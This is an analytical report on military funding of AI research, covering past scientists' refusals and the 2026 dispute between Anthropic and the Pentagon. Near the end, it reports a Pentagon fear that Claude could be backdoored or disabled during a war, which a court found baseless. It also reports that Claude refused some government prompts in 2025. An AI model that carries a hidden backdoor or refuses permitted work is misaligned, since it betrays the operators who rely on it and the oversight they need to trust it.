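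A researcher who lets a military funding agency veto her publications may be unable to hire a Chinese doctoral student. Under US export rules, explaining a controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it, even if they work in the same laboratory. The rules exempt basic research that the university is free to publish, but she may lose that exemption by accepting the veto.

The damage to scepticism seems the most serious. Merton thought fraud was rare in science because experts check each other's work, and he saw no good evidence that scientists are unusually honest people. If he was right, secret research loses its main protection against wishful thinking. For example, outsiders cannot check the DASH-3 scores without the Air Force's unpublished criteria.

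Merton knew that war strains universalism too. In 1914, 93 German scientists and scholars, including Max Planck, signed a manifesto that set off a quarrel with their French and English colleagues. Scientists accused "enemy" researchers of dishonesty and incompetence.

Scientific norms are ideals that many scientists do not fully share. In a survey reported in *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, only small majorities were committed to sharing, scepticism and universalism. A small majority also thought that researchers should change their interests to get funding. Funders other than the military can therefore also steer research.

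### What do the grant calls ask for?

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied how the US Defense Department describes the research it wants. They started with 46,175 calls for proposals from the government's grants website, issued between late 2007 and late 2023, and kept only the PDF files from the department's own calls, which left 7,187 documents.

To analyse these calls, they built a search engine, grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters (usually the year), and used a program to sort passages into 40 topics. They then closely read selected documents from three recurring programmes for basic research and from 101 search results for "AI" among the calls of the research agency DARPA.

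Many researchers consider basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular product in mind, a morally safer kind of military work. Widder and colleagues think it is less safe than it seems. In the 2024 call for its Vannevar Bush fellowship, the US Department of Defense invites "blue sky" research but also requires a link to "long-term national security needs". Under another programme, for historically Black colleges, the Army suggests that work on laser sensing could support artillery targeting. In a 2022 call more closely related to command software, DARPA asks for trustworthy autonomous systems for uses including logistics, planning, and command and control, and lists a faster "operational tempo" among the benefits.

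Universities have their own generous definitions of non-weapons research. Carnegie Mellon counted an autonomous tactical vehicle named Crusher as "non-weapons" research because the university had not mounted any weapons on it.

Widder and colleagues call the relationship "mutual enlistment" because researchers learn to present their ideas as solutions to military problems, while the agencies adopt whatever methods researchers currently find exciting. In 2018 the department complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind today's image recognition and language models, and refused to fund it in several calls for proposals. By 2024 it was asking for AI in applied mathematics, neuroscience and materials science.

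The agencies often justify further spending by praising a method's success, then pointing out that it does not yet work under realistic conditions. Widder and colleagues call this the "one small problem" argument. In a 2021 call, for instance, the department praised reinforcement learning for its success at chess and Go, then questioned its use for practical problems. The argument is not unique to the military, since a cancer charity might describe a promising drug in the same way.

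Widder and colleagues chose which documents to read closely and present their findings as indicative, so they cannot say how many calls mention a battlefield. They also examined what the department hoped to fund rather than what researchers did with the money, and a professor who mentions artillery in a proposal may go on to do purely theoretical work.

A further reply draws on a footnote in Merton's essay, where he accepts that a country's circumstances may lead its scientists to work on some problems rather than others, but says this does not affect which answers are true. Widder and colleagues show that the Pentagon tries to influence which questions researchers study, but they do not show that it corrupts the answers.

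The choice of which questions to fund still matters to people who need answers to the others. In 2016 the US defence department used the neuroscience part of its Vannevar Bush programme to seek links between brains and machines that would help people recover from brain injuries. In later calls, it wanted such links to connect soldiers with AI systems.

Widder and colleagues are most convincing when they argue that the term "basic research" shields scientists from moral questions about military uses of their work. A theorist can't determine whether she is complicit in those uses from the budget line that funds her, but she can at least read what the agency hopes to do with her algorithm.

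### How much money is involved?

Most US military research money goes to developing and testing equipment. In 2022 the Defense Department accounted for 41 percent of the federal research and development budget, according to Widder and colleagues, but spent less than a tenth of that on basic and applied research combined. Basic research received about a third as much as applied research, or less than 2.5 percent of the department's total.

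Carnegie Mellon gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Department of Defense, so its deans have a strong reason to avoid offending the department.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite a sixteenfold rise in the potential value of US defence contracts for AI, from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023. Potential value is the most that contracts could eventually pay, rather than actual spending. Widder and colleagues cite a report that defence spending on AI nearly tripled over the same period. Both figures are dated, and neither measures how much money reached universities.

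The available budget figures for the US, the EU and Canada measure different things:

- The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development, testing and evaluation in its 2024 budget.
- The EU set up its European Defence Fund with €7.95 billion for 2021 to 2027, a third of it for research, but this covers all defence technology.
- Canada plans to increase defence-related research and development by 85 percent and names AI as a key sector, as Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia report.

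Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia expect academics to depend more on military money. This is plausible, but nobody can say how far it has gone without a figure for the share of university AI research that armies pay for.

### A warning from AI researchers

The best-known warning about what comes next is *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024), which makes separate arguments about war and science.

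The argument about war is that voters turn against a war when many of their own troops die, so leaders can start or escalate one more easily if machines do the fighting. This would be true even if the weapons never hit a civilian by mistake, and the effect would grow as the weapons improved. If machines halved the deaths in each war but leaders then fought three wars instead of one, total deaths would rise by half.

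Simmons-Edler and colleagues have only indirect evidence for this. They cite research suggesting that military dominance does not always bring stability and can lead to more small conflicts and terrorism. Autonomous weapons might also help a small country defend itself, which could deter an invader. The researchers concede that a country might have to build fully autonomous weapons if it had no other way to stop an aggressor's.

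This argument hardly applies to planning software, because an army that plans faster still has to send its soldiers into combat. A follow-up paper, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), blurs the difference by defining "AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems" so broadly that the term includes software that only advises on the use of force. Its examples include Maven and Lavender. There are good reasons to regulate both, but neither replaces soldiers in the way the 2024 argument requires.

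The two papers argue that civilian and military AI have so much in common that governments will start to treat civilian advances as military secrets. They warn of limits on publication, less collaboration across borders, and restrictions on foreign researchers and on travel. They also predict that armies will draw more university scientists into military programmes.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues think most such restrictions would fail anyway. In 2024 they found that the performance threshold in US export rules for powerful chips was 48 times higher than the performance of the chip in the V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in autonomous swarms. Restrictions on people can also backfire. Early in the Cold War, the US expelled the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who went on to found China's rocket programme.

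In 2025 they added that a university data centre could become a lawful military target if an army relied on it. They extend this worry to individual researchers, which seems to go too far, because the rule they cite concerns objects, and civilians lose their protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting.

### Which predictions have come true?

The prediction about travel has proved the most accurate. By May 2026, leading AI specialists at private Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). In September, China added exit bans for people it believes endanger its industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Later that month, Sizov relayed a Bloomberg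 report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips.

The cause is less clear. Chinese officials had become more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing forced Meta to undo. That worry is as much about economic power as about weapons. China had also restricted some people's travel for years before these rules.

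In March 2026, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, disrupted international collaboration by publishing a handbook that appeared to bar submissions from any institution under US sanctions. That would have excluded Chinese companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. China's largest federation of scientists called for a boycott, and Chinese professional bodies withdrew travel funding for the conference.

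Four days after publishing the handbook, NeurIPS apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers, and corrected the rule. By then some researchers outside China had joined the boycott, including a computer scientist in Singapore who refused to review papers. In April, The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported that the fallout had continued and that some Chinese scientists had declined to help oversee the reviews.

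The incident shows how quickly such a rule can divide a field, even when the organisers did not intend it to. It is weaker evidence that military AI was the cause, because the conference was trying to comply with general sanctions law, as it still must. The US Treasury had to reverse a similar ruling in 2004, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. That ruling would have required journals to get the Treasury's permission to edit papers from countries under trade embargoes.

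The prediction about foreign researchers is harder to credit as a forecast because Simmons-Edler and colleagues, writing in 2024, could already point to US visa bans on some Chinese scientists. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor in London, told The Transmitter that he had never attended NeurIPS, partly because US visas are hard to get.

There is little public sign that militaries are censoring civilian AI papers, which was the most drastic prediction. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from just under 9,500 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025. These figures exclude papers that researchers never submitted because a sponsor or employer objected, but they do not suggest that the field has stopped publishing.

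### Do armies or companies keep more secrets?

Defence agencies have also paid for much open AI research. Simmons-Edler and colleagues accept that defence-funded university work is neither new nor a major threat to academic freedom when it has no close connection to combat. Carnegie Mellon normally requires that its researchers be free to publish work funded by military grants, but it allows restricted work in semi-autonomous units and, by exception, in academic departments.

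Gururaja acknowledges that military funding partly supports his work, although not the study of grant calls. Lushenko works at the US Army War College. Both were still able to publish criticism of military AI, so taking military money does not always stop researchers from speaking out.

Company secrecy may now be a greater obstacle than military secrecy to studying the most capable models. COA-GPT, a paper by Army researchers, describes its own method but could not give the size or training data of GPT-4 Turbo, the model it used, because OpenAI had not published them.

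Merton thought that treating technology as private property was incompatible with sharing scientific results. He noted that Einstein and other scientists had patented their work to keep it available to the public.

Military secrecy is usually harder to get around than commercial secrecy. A rival laboratory can rediscover a company's training method and publish it, but a scientist who reveals classified results may go to prison. With command software, military secrecy also hides how often the software is wrong in use, which is the more important evidence. Both kinds of secrecy can apply to a new platform if the company won't explain its model and the army won't release the results.

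In 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues proposed that universities treat military funding like industry funding, with ethics training and oversight, rather than give it all up. In 2025 they added that universities should disclose this funding and that students should do classified work only if they choose to. These measures would address the theorist's second grant better than her first. If an agency lets her publish everything, other researchers can criticize her results, but the results are also available to every other army.

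## What did earlier refusals achieve?

When a researcher's grant lets her publish everything, any army can read her results. The mathematician Norbert Wiener faced this problem in 1947 and refused to share his work. Researchers have since tried resignations, pledges, petitions and boycotts. Such protests can have three outcomes, which people often confuse: the institution changes course, the project stops, or the military never gets the capability. Google changed course over Project Maven, for example, but the project continued.

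### Wiener's letter

During the Second World War, Wiener wrote a paper for a US government research committee. A guided-missile researcher at an aircraft company later asked him for a copy, and Wiener refused in an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he wrote, providing scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act". In January 1947 he also cancelled a talk at a conference on computing machines because the military had paid for it. Strand recounts in *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut* that the cancellation made national news.

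Wiener's refusal to share the paper withheld almost nothing. The paper belonged to the government, Wiener told the man who requested it to ask there, and he admitted that he was protesting only "pro forma". In *Pure Science*, a column in a socialist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited use. Wiener also said he did not expect to publish future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". This position went further, but it could cover only work whose military use he could foresee.

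Missile development went ahead despite Wiener's refusal, and one of his reasons became outdated. He wrote that the only practical use of guided missiles was "to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately". This was plausible in 1947, when the best-known example was the German V-2, which could miss a whole city, but later missiles could hit a single vehicle. His moral objection rested partly on an assumption about accuracy.

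### Strategic Computing

The closest precedent for today's command software is the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA launched in 1983. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) puts its cost at $1 billion over ten years. The initiative funded new chips, AI research and three showcase projects, which *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists as robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle management software for the Navy. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, won support in Washington by naming such applications. His colleague Robert Kahn thought it somewhat foolish to promise them when the research was so uncertain, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

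The main critics belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which began in 1981 as a mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Three of its leaders, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, argued in 1984 that AI systems "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations" and therefore opposed using them for decisions that could have devastating consequences. In private, members debated whether to say that military computing was wrong or only that it would not work. Smith wanted the group to focus on the technical case.

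The initiative ran for its full term. Many computer scientists supported it, including some at the same Xerox centre, because it promised to shape their field for generations. The critics' organisation grew to 3,100 members by 1989, then shrank to 1,800 by 1995. Finn and DuPont explain that arguments about unreliable software lost force once the Cold War ended, and that the group turned to civil liberties online. Its 1984 warning still applies, since image recognition models fail in conditions their training did not cover.

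### Parnas and the missile shield

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), needed software that could detect a missile attack, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons on the ground and in space. David Parnas, a computer scientist, joined the programme's panel on battle management for $1,000 a day (*SDI*, Parnas, 1988). He resigned on 28 June 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, he was the first scientist hired by the programme who was known to have quit.

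Parnas had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft and did not object to weapons research. When he resigned, he submitted eight essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), which argue that nobody could ever trust the defense system's software.

The argument starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A bridge that can carry a 39-tonne truck and a 41-tonne truck can also carry a 40-tonne one. But software can fail on one combination of inputs even if it works on all the similar ones, and testing every combination soon becomes impossible. A program that depends on 30 independent yes-or-no conditions has about a billion combinations, which a machine running a thousand tests a second could test in 12 days. With 50 conditions, it would need about 36,000 years.

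Engineers deal with software errors by using the software and repairing it. Parnas describes programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks in Vietnam. The missile shield could not be corrected this way, because its first real use would be a nuclear war that might be over in about an hour. The enemy would choose the decoys and could destroy part of the computer network before or during the battle.

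Parnas then considered the proposed remedies. Mathematical proofs of correctness had covered only programs of well under 500 lines. A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for an unknown attack. AI programs of the time often copied experts' rules of thumb, which made the programs hard to predict, and some of the shield's tasks had no experts to copy. Parnas wrote that he could not build the system even with unlimited resources, and that he did not expect the next 20 years of research to change that.

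The panel he had left disagreed. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that the software would be within reach in several years, but called battle management "the paramount strategic defense problem". The panel wanted to change the shield's design so that its parts needed less coordination, which would simplify the software and let engineers judge the whole from tests of small parts. This is a good answer to the complaint about complexity, but less convincing about enemy surprises, since a decoy that fools one part of the shield may fool all of them.

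Parnas kept some influence after he resigned. He told a congressional committee that the country could not trust SDI's software, as Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*. Congress also ordered a study of SDI, including its software, and Parnas sat on the advisory panel. The Office of Technology Assessment's resulting report, *SDI* (1988), found a significant probability that the shield would suffer a catastrophic failure, defined as losing at least 90 percent of its performance, the first time it was used in a real war. SDI officials replied that the problems were manageable, and that the military had fielded the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship defence system without testing them completely.

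### The pledge to refuse SDI money

Academics at Cornell and the University of Illinois organised a boycott of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Signers pledged to "neither solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the text reprinted in Thomsen's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (2018). By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. That autumn, The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'* reported nearly 7,000 signers, including almost 60 percent of the faculty in 20 leading physics departments. Hundreds of British scientists made a similar pledge, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*.

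Scientists at industrial and government laboratories usually could not choose who funded them, so for some, signing a pledge would have meant promising to resign. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' under the gun* reported in June 1986 that more than 1,600 of them had instead petitioned the Senate to slow the programme's growth.

The boycott could not deprive SDI of the people it needed. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden of the SDI office said that very little of its work was basic research and that few engineers had signed. When the office began recruiting academics in 1985, it received about 3,000 enquiries. But the organisers' strategy did not depend on a shortage of scientists. John Kogut, a physicist who helped design the petition, said that slower growth would give Congress time to reassess the programme and end it. Signatories also argued in the pledge that researchers who took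 the money would make SDI look respectable, whatever their private views.

Refusing SDI money was a bigger step than opposing SDI. In a poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists, 54 percent called SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29 percent disagreed, yet 77 percent favoured basic laboratory research on it. The engineer Jack Ruina, who shared the worries about SDI's goals, urged "extreme caution" about pressuring colleagues in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* (Ruina). Scientists also faced pressure from the Pentagon, where a senior official, Donald Hicks, told senators he was not interested in funding people who openly rejected the department's aims, even for basic research.

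The US spent $22 billion on SDI in eight years, according to Finn and DuPont, but never deployed the shield. Congress gave the programme less than its planners wanted. The pledge may have contributed to that, but so did the cost and the technical problems, and then the Cold War ended. The research also outlasted the plan. *Missile Defense Reimagined* credits SDI with advances in sensors, interceptors, and command and control, and describes Golden Dome, the missile shield the US is now developing, as its successor.

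### Google, KAIST and DeepMind

In 2018 more than 3,100 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, and a small group resigned. Google said it was only helping the military recognise objects in drone footage. Hundreds of academics supported the employees in a letter from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, described in the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military* (2018). Suchman, who had criticised Strategic Computing in 1984, helped write the letter. This time her main worry was that Maven would lead to more profiling and guilt by association in the US drone programme, and make targeted killing less accountable.

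The academics had three demands, which Google met to different degrees:

| Demand | What Google did |
|---|---|
| End the Maven contract | Let the contract expire in 2019 |
| Develop no military technology, and keep personal data out of military operations | Continued to accept other military work |
| Stay out of autonomous weapons and support a ban | Ruled out AI for weapons in June 2018 without backing a ban, then dropped the rule in February 2025 |

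Maven continued after Google left, with other suppliers, above all Palantir. The Space Review reports that it became a programme of record in 2023, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. It has grown from spotting objects to recommending weapons, the kind of change the employees who objected had feared. There seems to be no public estimate of how long Google's departure delayed Maven, if it did.

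The other protest of 2018 targeted KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a research centre with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. More than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries said they would stop working with KAIST until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He did so within days, adding that KAIST had never intended to build such weapons, and the researchers ended the boycott. The threat probably worked so quickly because a university needs foreign collaborators and KAIST had to give up little to make this promise.

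The Future of Life Institute called the KAIST boycott successful, and it did achieve what the organisers had demanded. But the KAIST centre had also announced work on AI-based command and decision systems. Because the boycott targeted autonomous weapons, KAIST could satisfy the boycotters and still help to build planning software.

In May 2024 about 200 employees of Google DeepMind, roughly 5 percent of the AI laboratory's staff, signed a letter about Google's contracts with armed forces. They asked their leaders to investigate whether militaries were using DeepMind's technology, cut off any that were, and create a body to prevent future use. Google replied that its cloud contract with the Israeli government was not aimed at military work related to weapons or intelligence. Google did not cut off its military customers, and Gemini, which DeepMind develops, later became the first model on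 GenAI.mil.

The 2018 protest's greater success is more likely due to its smaller demand than to the share of staff who signed. In 2018 Google could satisfy its staff by giving up one contract, whereas the 2024 letter would have restricted the whole cloud business. The 3,100 signatures in 2018 came from less than 4 percent of the roughly 85,000 people Google's parent company then employed.

### Do delay, rules and new terms count?

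| Protest | Institution changed course | Project stopped | Capability prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1947 | No | No | No |
| Strategic Computing, 1984 | No | No | No |
| SDI pledge, 1985–86 | Partly, as officials described a more modest shield | Eventually, for several reasons | Full shield never built, components survived |
| Google and Maven, 2018 | Yes | No | No |
| KAIST, 2018 | Gave a promise | No | Unknown |
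| DeepMind, 2024 | No | No | No |

None of these protests clearly succeeded in preventing a military capability. That is a hard standard for people who control only their own labour, and some of them had other aims.

Delay can be useful, depending on what happens in the meantime. Suppose the contractor's planning tool would lead to 100 wrongful deaths over ten years. If protests delay it by a year and the army still retires it on the original date, they prevent about ten deaths. If the tool enters and leaves service a year later, they prevent none, unless the army uses the year to fix mistakes. Kogut thought a delay would give Congress time to reconsider SDI, but no comparable decision was pending when Google left Maven.

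Google's public rule against AI for weapons outlasted the dispute that produced it. It lasted more than six years, and the DeepMind staff appealed to it in their letter. But it applied only to Google, which could drop it whenever it chose, and it never covered military work in general. New terms count as success only if they restrict what the protesters object to, so the assurance from KAIST matters a lot to someone concerned about autonomous weapons but little to someone who objects to command software.

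### Which objections survive better technology?

The claim that a system cannot work attracts people, such as Parnas, who would never join a protest against weapons. The physicists polled in 1986 mostly opposed the missile shield, but more of them approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine and the cruise missile.

Officials can answer this kind of objection without giving up the project. The Eastport group proposed a different design, and others lowered the goal. Worden complained of a "misconception" among physicists that SDI was meant to be a perfect defence, although Reagan had spoken of making nuclear weapons obsolete. The pledge's signers already had a reason to refuse either version, since they had argued that a reliable shield was not feasible and that a partial one would speed up the arms race.

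Some people told Parnas they knew the software could not be built but wanted the money to continue because it might pay for good research. He asked whether that was honest towards the public, and by 1988 he was calling SDI a violation of professional responsibility. It is wrong to take money for a system one believes to be impossible, but this moral objection depends on the technical one and no longer applies once the system becomes possible.

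Officials can also wait for the technology to improve. Some of Parnas's 1985 premises no longer hold. Computer-checked proofs now cover programs far longer than 500 lines, AI can write both code and proofs, and image recognition no longer depends on rules written by experts, though its mistakes are still hard to predict. His 20-year forecast was never tested because nobody finished the shield.

His points about the enemy have held up better, because better programming does not let anyone rehearse a real nuclear attack or find out beforehand which decoys the enemy will use. The same points apply to Golden Dome. The programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, calls command and control its "secret sauce", GovConWire reports. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, says that machines must make the decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous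 battle management, former DOD official says*). DefenseScoop's commentary *Golden Dome cyber protection must be design choice, not afterthought* (2026) warns of a shield that works in theory and "collapses when America needs it most".

This argument mostly doesn't apply to Maven, because soldiers and developers have corrected it over years of exercises, which is how Parnas said software becomes reliable. His reasoning is therefore a strong objection to relying on AI in a nuclear crisis, but a much weaker one to using it to plan artillery fire. Someone who objects to Maven only because it makes mistakes would have to accept a version that made none, even if the army used it to attack far more targets.

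## What happened when AI companies and their staff set limits in 2026?

In February 2025 Google deleted the list of AI uses it had promised in 2018 to avoid, which included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, defended the change in a blog post, arguing that democracies should lead AI development. Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law, but no longer named any military use it would refuse.

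The Pentagon strategy that Hegseth issued in January 2026 requires every contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use", so suppliers cannot forbid any use the law allows. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused to accept this term.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was willing to do military work. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms were looser for the military than for the public, allowing the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

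In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully hold people's travel records, purchases and public posts but lack the staff to combine them for millions of people. Software can combine them without the extra staff or any change in the law.

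Amodei objected to autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet do it reliably. Like Parnas's objection to the missile shield, this objection depends on the state of the technology, so a better model could remove it. The objection to mass surveillance would remain, because a more capable model would make such surveillance easier.

Both limits existed only as written terms. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

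### Why the Pentagon rejected them

The Pentagon's simplest objection to the limits was that a supplier should not tell an army what it may do within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also feared delays. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If drones were approaching a bridge and only software could aim quickly enough, an officer would have to phone Anthropic while the drones were in the air. That would be unworkable, but the two sides could have written the exceptions into the contract beforehand.

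A second worry was that Claude might refuse a request in the middle of an operation. A judge called this a "deeply sobering prospect", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Claude had already refused some government prompts in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

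But the worry about refusals is largely separate from the two limits, which were contract terms. Claude refuses requests because of how Anthropic trained it, so if Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's terms, the copy of Claude already on military computers would have been just as likely to refuse.

Michael's third reason was distrust of Anthropic. In a four-page memorandum, he warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war, or hide a backdoor in it. The District Court found no evidence for this. Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has it, and the Pentagon and cloud companies test any replacement first. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

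The remaining concern was distrust of the company itself. Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press, and of an executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. A customer can have good reason to distrust a supplier without proof of sabotage, especially when the same people will train the next version. That is a reason to buy from another supplier, which the Pentagon was free to do.

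### From an ultimatum to a ban

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude a company from sensitive systems, or he might invoke the 1950 Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both dangerous and indispensable.

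Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and similar departments six months to phase them out. Hegseth then barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, his order stopped those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

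Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude, including in the war with Iran, and negotiations continued. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement, which seems inconsistent with the suspicion of sabotage.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. According to the extracts OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

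The clause on weapons forbids only what another rule already forbids, so if the Pentagon relaxes its policy on autonomous weapons, the clause relaxes too. OpenAI also planned to run the models in the cloud with its own safety filters and to involve staff with security clearances. These measures could restrict more than the clause does, because OpenAI controls them, but outsiders cannot check what the filters block. Amodei, whose company had just lost the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI, dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that later leaked.

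In April, Google reached an agreement for classified work. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the agreement covers any lawful government purpose. Under the reported terms, Google's AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operations. These terms are weaker than Anthropic's, which prohibited both uses.

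### What the employees asked for

In late February, employees of Google and OpenAI had warned in an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, that the Pentagon was trying to win over each company by making it fear that the other would give in. They asked their leaders to stand together and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. By the day of the Pentagon's deadline, more than 300 Google employees and more than 60 OpenAI employees had signed, and the number kept growing.

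The letter was a direct response to the Pentagon's ability to replace a company that refused, since Anthropic's refusal would have been a bigger problem for the Pentagon if the next two companies had also refused. The letter failed at OpenAI within hours. Even refusals from all three companies might not have been enough, because Hegseth had told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns.

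In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. They argued that the designation was an arbitrary use of power that would discourage open debate about AI's risks, and that the Pentagon could have bought from another company instead. They also defended suppliers' limits as a safeguard while no law covers these uses. Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists the brief among those filed in Washington, where the employees signed in their personal capacities. In the brief, they asked the judges to protect Anthropic but demanded nothing of their own employers.

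In April, more than 560 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work, a much larger demand than Anthropic's two limits. They argued that Google cannot see what happens on a classified network and so cannot enforce a narrower limit. Anthropic's experience supports this, since it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude either. Google went ahead with its agreement anyway. The signers were about 0.3 percent of the staff of Google's parent company, compared with nearly 4 percent in the Maven protest of 2018. In June, rights groups and researchers published a joint statement that also went further than Anthropic's limits.

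### Planning stayed outside the limits

The companies argued with the Pentagon about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but hardly at all about software that prepares human decisions. The table compares their terms with the April letter.

| | Planning, and target lists that a person approves | Autonomous weapons | Mass surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
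| OpenAI's contract | Allowed | Forbidden where law or policy requires human control | Forbidden if intentional |
| Google's agreement, as reported | Allowed | "Not intended" without human oversight | "Not intended" |
| April letter | No classified work | No classified work | No classified work |

At the river, Claude could have drafted the three plans, ranked the artillery targets and written the orders without breaching either of Anthropic's limits. In his public refusal, Amodei listed operational planning among the military's existing uses of Claude, as evidence that Anthropic supported national defence.

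The limit on autonomous warfare requires only that a person approve each strike, so an officer who approves targets faster than he can check them still complies with it. An AI that advised threatening a nuclear attack would not breach the limit either, because a person would decide whether to follow the advice. The limit on surveillance protects only Americans. Both limits would allow a list of suspected militants like the one attributed to Lavender if the people on it were foreigners and officers approved the strikes.

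Anthropic had some reason to keep its demands narrow. Fifteen outside briefs supported the company in Washington, including some from former military leaders, former judges and technology trade groups, and one supported the government. Some of Anthropic's supporters would probably not have defended a company that refused all military planning. But the narrow demands did not persuade the Pentagon, which objected in principle to a supplier setting any terms.

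The April letter covered planning, but only on classified networks. Gemini was already available on GenAI.mil for unclassified work, so even if Google had agreed to everything in the letter, an officer could still have asked Gemini to compare two unclassified supply plans.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

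| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law is aimed at | "An adversary" who may sabotage a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate one |
| Did the law permit the designation? | No | Yes |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic had no hearing beforehand | Yes, it got prompt notice and a chance to respond |

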